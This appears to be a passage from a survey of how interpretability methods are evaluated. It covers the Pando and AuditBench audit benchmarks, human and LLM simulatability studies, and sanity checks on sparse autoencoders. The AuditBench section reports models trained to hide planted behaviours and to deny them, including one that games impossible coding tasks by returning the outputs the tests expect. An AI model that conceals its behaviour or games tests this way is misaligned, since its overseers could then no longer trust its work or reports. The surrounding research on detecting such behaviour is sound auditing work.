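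Relevance patching has a clearer advantage in identifying which facts the rule uses. Zhong and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the named facts that are right) and recall (the share of the right facts that the agent names):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the rule uses condition and price and the agent names only price, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. For models without explanations, agents with relevance patching averaged 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for agents with examples alone and 68.0% for the voting trees. The advantage is much smaller when measured by accuracy, because predicting decisions also requires the exact thresholds, such as $40,000, which are harder to recover from ten examples. For rules with four facts, even agents with relevance patching reached only 60.8% accuracy.

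### What the tools track

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into a score for each fact in the car setting, using 80 models and the five facts with only two possible values, such as new or used. They then calculated the share of the total variation in these scores that depends on which fact is being scored, the further share added by the fact's value, and the further share added by whether the model's rule uses the fact.

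| Tool | Which fact it is | Added by its value | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Plain gradients | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features chosen by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The average scores help explain these shares. The logit lens gives "brand" an average score of −9.9 when the rule ignores brand and −9.5 when the rule uses it. For "condition", the averages are −4.0 and −3.3. Condition therefore scores higher than brand on average whether or not either matters to the decision, so an agent that reads these scores learns mostly which words the model tends to favour.

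Relevance patching gives brand an average score of 3.0 when the rule ignores it and 10.2 when the rule uses it. For condition, the averages are 2.5 and 9.0. Each of the five facts averages at least 9.0 when the rule uses it and at most 3.9 when it doesn't. The tool is still far from perfect on a single input, since about 39% of the variation in its scores comes from none of these three sources. For one car, in a model that said yes to every used car, it scored condition at 7.85 and price, which was irrelevant, at 6.82.

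The features from sparse autoencoders fail in two ways. When features were chosen by gradient, their descriptions hardly ever mentioned the facts. Another version, which kept only features with relevant descriptions, gave the agent plenty of features for BMWs, car models and vehicle safety. These are active because the text is about a car, and the agent cannot tell which of them affect the decision.

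However, Pando suits gradient methods. Zhong and colleagues counted a fact as relevant if giving it random new values 10,000 times changed the decision in more than 1% of cases, and gradients estimate something very similar. An auditor who could run the model that many times would find the relevant facts without looking inside it. The gaps between methods also narrowed as Zhong and colleagues raised the number of examples to 50. The results are therefore most relevant to audits where informative inputs are hard to find.

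### Hidden behaviours in a larger model

AuditBench uses the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of the 14 behaviours into the model in two ways, once with conversations that show the behaviour and once with documents that describe it. They then trained each version not to confess, once with a milder method and once with a stronger one, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

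With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a second language model wrote the openings of many texts, and the target model continued them outside the usual chat format. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because steered models produced confessions to faults they did not have.

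The results varied greatly with how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points for models given the stronger training. The text-continuation tool reached 86.6% on some of the models trained on documents, probably because continuing a document is close to what these models were trained to do. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points for models trained on conversations and given the stronger training.

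An agent can fail even when its tool has found something useful. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder highlighted features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. On another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the autoencoder's features raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Agents succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with text continuation, so the features were useful but not needed.

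### Whether the known answer is really known

A model can follow a planted rule without containing anything like a decision tree. It might store the answers for common combinations of facts, or add up evidence and correct the total in special cases. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models represent the rules as trees, so circuit tracing might be correct if it showed no tree in one of them. Pando can therefore test whether a tool identifies the facts that matter and helps to predict decisions, but not whether it describes the mechanism correctly.

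InterpBench gives firmer knowledge of the mechanism, but its networks are tiny and each performs a single task. This trade-off is hard to avoid. Researchers who train a model in the ordinary way cannot be sure it learned the algorithm they had in mind, but forcing it to use that algorithm may make the model unusual in ways that affect the method under test.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of Pando's car-buying models that gave no explanations. The quality of their general conversation had dropped to 85.7% of the original model's. Their written reasoning on maths problems scored 46.7% for naturalness, where 100% would mean that a judge could not tell it from the original's. Wang and colleagues then retrained models on the same rules with a gentler method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The logit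 lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation recovered most. This is only a correlation, but the fine-tuning, rather than the tool, may account for some of the logit lens's poor results in Pando.

### Whether success transfers

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. The researchers gave small models one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained each habit in seven ways, adjusting the training so that nearly all versions showed the habit about equally often. They then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a related tool on the models.

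How well a tool revealed a habit still depended strongly on the training method, and the best method for one habit or tool was often not the best for another. The most realistic method, which mixed the habit into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards, often produced models that were harder to read. Models that learned the habit by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. A tool that finds habits added by narrow fine-tuning may therefore miss those a model picks up in ordinary training.

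This result concerns a different kind of realism from the retraining of Pando's models, so it doesn't conflict with the finding there that the logit lens worked better on a more natural model. Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. But a model can keep its general abilities whether its habit came from narrow fine-tuning or from a large and varied set of training data. A realistic test therefore needs to consider both how much general ability a model has kept and how it was trained into its habit.

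### Why failure in an easy setting still counts

In response to doubts about realism, Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in a small, single-task network will not find faithful circuits in the largest models. Zhong and colleagues similarly regard their negative results as a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits. Ten labelled facts and a short rule are about as simple as a hidden policy could be, so a tool that does not help uncover such a policy is unlikely to uncover a subtler one.

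This argument is convincing only if the constructed model is easier in every respect that matters to the method. InterpBench's networks have very small gradients, which may make them harder for gradient methods than ordinary models are. A damaged model may be harder to read with the logit lens. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original Gemma might fit a fine-tuned copy badly, so Zhong and colleagues mixed general text into the training of some models to keep them closer to the original. Even with these models, the autoencoder's features gave agents little or no advantage over examples alone, which makes poor fit a less likely explanation for the result.

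Repeating the test on models built in several ways guards against such accidents. A method that fails on all of them is probably at fault, and success across all of them is less likely to depend on one training recipe. Relevance patching kept its lead in all three Pando settings, but all 720 models were made from the same version of Gemma with the same kind of fine-tuning.

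## Testing whether people can predict the model better

The auditors in Pando and AuditBench were language models, which can read long lists of feature descriptions more easily than people can. If people are going to use an explanation, researchers also need to know whether it helps them. Researchers can test this by having people predict what the model will do, with and without the explanation, and comparing the predictions with the model's actual outputs. How well people can predict a model's outputs is called its simulatability, and an explanation is useful in this sense if it makes their predictions more accurate. This is a better test than asking people whether they find the explanation convincing, which only measures plausibility.

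### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation.

| Level | People and task | Example: a model that helps to diagnose pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, real task | Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations |
| Human-grounded | Lay people, simplified task | Volunteers predict the model's output from a short list of symptoms |
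| Functionally grounded | No people | A program counts the conditions in each explanation, on the assumption that shorter ones are clearer |

Working with doctors gives the most direct evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the explanations with ones that experts write. But experts' time is expensive, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, describes such studies as rare. Studies with lay people cost less and let researchers control the difficulty of the task, though an explanation that helps a lay person may not help a doctor.

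A measure that doesn't involve human subjects is only as reliable as its assumption about what people can use. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend such measures mainly for kinds of explanation that have already worked in human experiments, for immature methods, and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Deletion tests and null models don't need people either, but they test whether an explanation fits the model, and an explanation can fit well even if nobody can use it.

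### Predicting before and after an explanation

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with the model's output and predicts what the model will do when the input changes. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking people which change would produce a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave people ready-made edits instead, which makes it easier to score answers in large numbers.

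They tested 32 undergraduates on two kinds of neural network. One kind labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four steps:

1. The participant studies 16 inputs, each with its true label and the model's prediction.
2. Without looking back, the participant predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
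3. The participant studies the original 16 inputs again, now with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the model's output for the same new inputs again.

The change in participants' accuracy between steps 2 and 4 measures how useful the explanations are. In the counterfactual test, participants saw each input, its true label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

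In the forward test, people never saw explanations for the inputs on which they had to predict the model's output, because many explanations contain that output. LIME, for example, approximates the model around one input with a weighted sum of words or values, and it also shows the predicted probability, so people could just copy the prediction.

Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs. The film-review model was right about 81% of the time, so on ordinary reviews a participant could score about 81% by giving the true label and ignoring the model. They used equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each label, which lowers that score to 50%. In the counterfactual test, about half of the edits changed the model's prediction. Participants had to answer every question, because an explanation that covers only a few inputs could look excellent if people could skip the rest.

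### Which explanations helped

Hase and Bansal collected 1,103 answers in forward tests and 1,063 in counterfactual tests. Before seeing explanations, participants were right 69.7% of the time in forward tests and 63.1% in counterfactual tests. The table gives the change in accuracy after the explanations, in percentage points with 95% margins of error.

| Explanation | Forward | Counterfactual |
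|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor (words or values that nearly guarantee the prediction) | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype (a similar known example) | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary (small edits that flip the prediction) | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four together | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only prototypes gave a statistically significant improvement, and only in the counterfactual test. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of data, LIME also helped on the income records, by 11.3 ± 8.8 points. But these groupings involve 20 comparisons in all, and neither p-value (0.032 and 0.014) would be significant after correcting for even ten. The study is therefore fairly weak evidence that any of these explanations helped.

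Participants might also improve simply because they studied the examples twice. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) points out that everyone saw the same inputs first without explanations and then with them. A control group that went through both rounds without explanations would show how much of the improvement comes from practice.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. They gave the combination of all four methods some of the highest ratings, although it did not clearly help them predict the model. For film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income records was almost the same. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict how useful an explanation is. These ranges are wide enough to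 allow a fairly strong relationship, so the study doesn't show that ratings are worthless, but they are not a substitute for the prediction test.

### How many answers a study needs

Suppose people predict a model correctly 60% of the time, and a researcher wants to detect an improvement to 65%. The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the improvement is real. With separate groups for the two conditions and a 5% significance threshold, the number of independent answers needed in each group is approximately

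n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The figure 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.842 from the power. Here n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,470 answers per group. Halving the improvement to be detected roughly quadruples this number.

Answers from the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person gives m answers and the correlation between two answers from one person is ρ, the researcher must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 32 answers each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.55. Each group then needs about 3,750 answers from nearly 120 people, compared with 46 people if the answers were independent.

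The choice of questions causes a similar problem. If everyone answers the same 32 questions, an explanation may happen to suit those questions, and recruiting more people won't reveal this. Hase and Bansal allowed for both problems by resampling participants and questions when they calculated their margins of error.

Testing the same people twice on the same questions can require far fewer answers. If explanations turn 15% of answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong, the net improvement is again 5 points, but about 780 pairs of answers are enough, before any adjustment for correlation. The smaller sample is the main advantage of a before-and-after design, but the drawback is that people may improve through practice rather than because of the explanations.

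Hase and Bansal had between 179 and 320 answers for each comparison. Their margin of error was typically 9 points, so the true improvement would have to be about 13 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most of their results are therefore compatible with both no effect and a useful one.

### Larger studies with pictures

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, or none, which removes the practice effect. People studied five pictures with an image classifier's predictions, predicted its output for seven new pictures without explanations, and repeated this twice with other pictures. One group saw heat maps drawn without using the classifier, to control for the possibility that any heat map makes people pay more attention.

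They divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of the group without explanations. After the first round on pictures of huskies and wolves, for example, people who had seen heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM were right 77.6% of the time and people without explanations were right 55.7% of the time, a ratio of 1.39. The table shows the ratios over all three rounds for some of the methods.

| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
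|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the picture) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, and a heat map that highlights snow makes this easy to see. Plain gradients barely helped with the huskies but were among the most useful methods for leaves from two plant families. No method helped with two species of fox. A method's success on one task is evidently a poor guide to its success on another.

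Colin and colleagues suspect that the fox task was hard because a heat map shows which parts of a picture the classifier uses, but not which features of those parts. Someone who learns that the ears matter still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their width or their shape. In support of this, the highlighted regions looked more alike across the two classes in the fox pictures than in the other tasks. This is plausible, but with only three tasks there could be other reasons.

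They also compared usefulness with scores on the deletion test, and found a weak relationship that was, if anything, negative. This is limited evidence against the deletion test, since the comparison covers six methods and only two tasks where any of them helped. Picard and colleagues showed that the ranking of methods on that test also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Even so, a researcher can't assume that the method with the best deletion score will help people most.

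A related study, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022), tested whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes. It consisted of 19 experiments with 50 people each. In some, people saw a photograph of a bird with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. With the other three methods, they accepted 53.6% to 62.8% of the incorrect ones.

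Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already believes. However, they had no group that judged predictions without explanations. People may trust classifiers anyway, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this trust the explanations caused.

In the main task, people saw explanations for four possible species, without the species' names, and chose the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would score 25%. With Grad-CAM, they scored 71.2% when the classifier's own prediction was correct but only 26.4% when it was wrong, so the maps gave almost no help in the cases where a person most needs to overrule the classifier. Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the stakes.

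### When language models explain themselves

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a heat map. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations help people predict GPT-4's answers. They used yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Their 28 volunteers saw a question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a related follow-up question. They did this without an explanation in one phase and with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer in the other. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-up questions that the researchers generated in different ways.

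Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct answers out of 700. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. If the two sets of 700 answers were independent, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about 5 percentage points. The margin may be smaller because both phases used the same questions. Even so, Hong and Roth go too far when they conclude that explanations help people predict the model, because the explanations made people much more confident but at best slightly more accurate.

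The result also varied with the type of follow-up question. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the follow-up added a relevant fact to the original question, and fell by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up. With only 100 answers per type in each phase, these differences could easily be chance. Still, researchers should choose the follow-up questions before they see any results, because otherwise they could pick a set that makes the explanations look more helpful than they are.

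The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. They did best when an explanation stated a rule that they could apply directly to the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation did not mention, they often had no basis for a prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a persuasive detail can lead someone to abandon a correct prediction.

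### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Most of these studies used students and online volunteers, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, worked with four chess grandmasters. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player, so its representations might contain ideas that people have not discovered. The researchers looked for directions in these representations that separate the lines of play AlphaZero prefers from weaker ones. They kept the directions that seemed to be missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples.

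The grandmasters first looked for the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in the same positions, and afterwards all four did better on new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The best move here means AlphaZero's move, so this is a kind of forward simulation, with real experts doing something close to their usual task. The result suggests that researchers can use a model's representations to select examples from which even very strong players can learn.

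The cause of the improvement is less clear. The later positions may have been easier, or the players may have needed practice with unusual puzzles. Studying AlphaZero's moves in any positions might have helped them just as much. There were also only four players, and if each were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16.

A stronger design would have each player also study AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen without the concepts, and would randomise which positions come before and after the teaching. If players improved more on the concepts they had studied, practice could not explain the difference. They might still have learned a related idea rather than the one the direction represents. The experiment also can't show that AlphaZero uses the direction to choose its moves, because that requires intervening on AlphaZero.

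### Letting a program take the test

A study with lay people is cheaper than researchers often assume. One of Kim and colleagues' experiments cost $70 for 50 participants. But designing a fair test takes time, and a researcher who wants to compare dozens of explanation methods can't test them all on people. Several groups have therefore replaced the participants with programs, and researchers use language models in the same way to score labels for sparse autoencoder features.

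In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a small machine-learning model, which they call an agent, on the same information that people would receive. They compared the agent's accuracy with people's on two new tasks. The first was to judge whether raising a particular input value would raise the target model's output. The second was to judge whether someone had filled in missing values in the target model's training data with the average, which is a common error. Each group had 20 people.

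| Explanation | Effect of raising a value: agent | People | Faulty data: agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP (each input's average contribution) | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM (a model that adds up a separate effect for each input) | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agent was far more accurate than people, but the same explanations stood out for both, LIME on the first task and SHAP and GAM on the second. Chen and colleagues recommend using agents to decide which explanations are worth testing on people, but don't propose replacing those tests. This seems sensible, because if an agent with a thousand training examples can't extract the answer from an explanation, a person with fifteen is unlikely to manage it. An agent's success shows only that the explanation contains the information.

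They also compared the agent with Hase and Bansal's results, and LIME again performed best for both. That comparison is less convincing because the agent received an explanation for each input on which it had to predict the model's output, which Hase and Bansal had avoided in their forward test.

Language models need no such training, so they are more convenient, but their predictions can differ a good deal from people's. In Hong and Roth's study of self-explanations, two language models also predicted the answers. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. The comparison is uneven because the language models also saw explanations from two other models. But on the questions that people answered, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

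Part of the language models' improvement may come from how their answers were scored. The models could decline to guess, and without explanations the weaker one scored only 40.5% on one type of question, below the 50% expected from random guessing. This suggests that declining counted as an error. If so, explanations could raise the score just by making the models guess more often.

An explanation can also help a simulator with the task itself, even if it contains no information about the target model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini was given a target model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. Adding the target model's written reasoning about the first question improved GPT-5-mini's predictions by 24.0 points for a Llama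 model, 18.4 for a Mistral model and 22.3 for a Qwen model.

The researchers then gave GPT-5-mini the Llama model's reasoning and had it predict the other two models. Its accuracy still improved by 18.2 points on average, compared with 20.3 when it had each model's own reasoning, so about nine-tenths of the improvement didn't depend on whose reasoning it was. The reasoning mostly helped GPT-5-mini work out what the passage said, or that the passage didn't contain an answer. Swapping in another model's explanation is an easy control to run, and it would be just as informative in studies with people.

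### Simulators that bypass the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines language models used as simulators, which try to predict a text classifier's outputs. In one condition, the simulator received only a description of the task and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's predictions. It still predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs on several datasets.

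Half of the classifier's predictions in the test were wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%. A score of 70% means that it matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Some texts apparently mislead both models. Balancing the data limits how well people can score by giving the true label, but it is not enough when the simulator tends to make the same mistakes as the target model.

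Adding explanations changed few of the simulators' predictions. Three of the four simulators became slightly more accurate, and the fourth, a Llama model, became less accurate. Very different explanations could produce the same score. In a task of telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart by their biographies, one method described the concept for dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as a concept that counts against the dentist class. The simulator scored 71.2% with both.

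Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" stops the simulator from solving the task from the names alone, but Poché and colleagues show that it creates another shortcut. They added a fake explanation method whose concepts were just the class names, so that it linked Class 0 to "surgeon". It contained nothing about how the classifier decides, but it scored higher than every real concept-based method because it revealed what the labels meant.

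They recommend including this fake method as a baseline, testing several simulators, using more inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and choosing tasks that a language model can't solve from its training alone. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

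### Useful falsehoods and unusable truths

A false explanation can improve people's predictions. Suppose a model decides on loans by postcode alone, but people are told that it uses only income. If the two rules give the same decision for 90% of applicants, someone who believes the explanation will predict those decisions correctly and get the other 10% wrong. A fair test would include many applicants for whom the rules give different decisions, but the researcher can only choose them after thinking of postcode as a rival explanation.

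A false explanation can also persuade people without improving their predictions. Their confidence and ratings will not show this, as the example of the volunteers who predicted GPT-4 illustrates. Researchers who collect confidence ratings should therefore report them next to accuracy, preferably with separate figures for right and wrong predictions.

A true explanation can be too complex to use. A complete list of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict what the model will do. BagNet, one of the image classifiers in *HIVE*, is a less extreme case. It draws a heat map for each possible class, adds up the values in each map and chooses the class with the highest total, so the maps show exactly the evidence it uses. People who saw four of these maps still identified BagNet's prediction only 50.4% of the time when it was right about the bird and 30.0% when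 it was wrong, because the totals were too similar to compare by eye. Another classifier, ProtoTree, uses a decision tree with 511 decision points. The full tree overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the researchers showed participants a much simpler version.

Some explanations are true and simple but don't cover the case people are asked to predict. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, a network judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. The Anchor explanation was that the word "bittersweet" nearly guarantees a positive prediction. Participants had to predict the network's output for an edited review, which replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made other changes. The explanation didn't cover what the network would do without "bittersweet". After seeing explanations of various kinds, participants gave only 7 correct answers out of 13.

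When people fail, a trained agent can help find out why. In Chen and colleagues' test with faulty data, the agent scored 100% with SHAP and people scored 67.4%. The explanations therefore contained the answer, but people could not always extract it. A clearer display or more practice might help them. With LIME, the agent reached only 75.9%, so even a perfect display would probably leave people guessing in many cases.

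## A worked case: features found by sparse autoencoders

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders with most of the checks described so far, and the results can seem to conflict because they concern different claims. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four of these claims: that the learned features recover a true underlying structure, that their descriptions are accurate, that the model uses them, and that they help with some practical task. The ambitious claim, that the features are the units the model computes with, combines the first and the third.

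That claim grew out of disappointment with neurons, the individual units inside a model's feed-forward steps. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not natural units for human understanding, because many respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A popular explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than numbers gives each concept its own direction and lets the directions overlap slightly. This works as long as few concepts are active at once. If it is right, a sparse autoencoder should be able to find the directions. It approximates a representation x as

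x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

where d_j is the direction of feature j, z_j is its strength on this input and b is a constant. One half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the strengths from x. The other half, the decoder, holds the directions. In the main experiments of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, x has 2,304 numbers and there are 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time.

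### The usual scores

Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the representations:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt representation and x̄ is the average one. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

For the automated interpretability score, a language model reads texts on which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of the feature. A second language model is given only that description and new texts, and predicts which of the texts activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

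Sparse probing tests whether a single feature is enough to detect a concept such as positive sentiment. The researcher picks the feature whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a probe on that feature alone. Random guessing would score 0.5.

Causal editing tests whether features can change one fact and leave others alone. The researcher copies some feature strengths from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages the success rates on these two parts. An edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5.

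### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders trained on Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with autoencoders trained on randomised copies of the same models. One kind of copy had random values for every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings and randomised the other weights. A third was the model before training. They also ran a control in which the trained model received new random numbers in place of a token's embedding each time the token appeared.

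A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, then judged whether each feature was active on marked words in new texts. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained model and the randomised copies overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Explained variance also tended to be closer between trained and randomised models than between either and the control. The interpretability score therefore seems to depend on words having consistent vectors, which random weights preserve, and hardly at all on what the layers have learned.

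Heap and colleagues claim only that the scores are similar in many settings. In the smallest Pythia models, the randomised copies scored noticeably lower, and in its 2023 study Anthropic had found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

They offer two possible causes and do not decide between them. Language may already consist of many concepts that each occur rarely, represented in a smaller number of dimensions, and random layers may simply preserve this structure. Alternatively, random layers may amplify such structure, or even create it. Small simulations show that both causes are plausible.

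The features of trained and randomised models did differ in a way that the usual scores don't measure. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature that is active only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as one would expect if features there become more abstract. In randomised models it stayed low, so many of their features apparently just detect a particular token, which is very easy to describe. Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, though, because the features in the control had high entropy but no describable meaning.

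Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder may correctly describe what a random network does to its input. As with probes, though, an autoencoder's results would be evidence of learned computation only if they were better for the trained network than for the random one.

### Planting the features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data with known ones. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They set each autoencoder to match the data, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active per data point. They scored how well it recovered the true directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

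Four sparse autoencoder designs were tested. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for every input. BatchTopK keeps that number only on average over a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka trains nested sets of features, each of which must rebuild the data.

When all planted features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, at an explained variance of about 0.67. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned feature. When some features were far more common than others, which is closer to real language, all four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%.

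The recovered features were almost all common ones, which explains how reconstruction could be decent when so few features were recovered. The planted features' frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, so the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An autoencoder that finds 9% of the features may therefore describe much of what happens on a typical input, but be of little help to an auditor looking for a rare behaviour.

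TopK's near-perfect result shows that the evenly distributed features could be recovered, so the data don't explain the other designs' poorer results. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active features. But the limit has to suit the data, and nobody knows the right one for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another experiment, with 128 planted features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% with 20 active features per input to 23.4% with 50.

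The planted features also occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in language. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. When all four designs used 20 active features, TopK's average best cosine similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three.

### Random parts in a real autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on layer 12 of a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters, and compared them with versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. The frozen decoder has fixed random directions. The frozen encoder has fixed random weights for deciding when a feature is active, but can still learn thresholds. The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These are the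 results for BatchTopK with 160 active features.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

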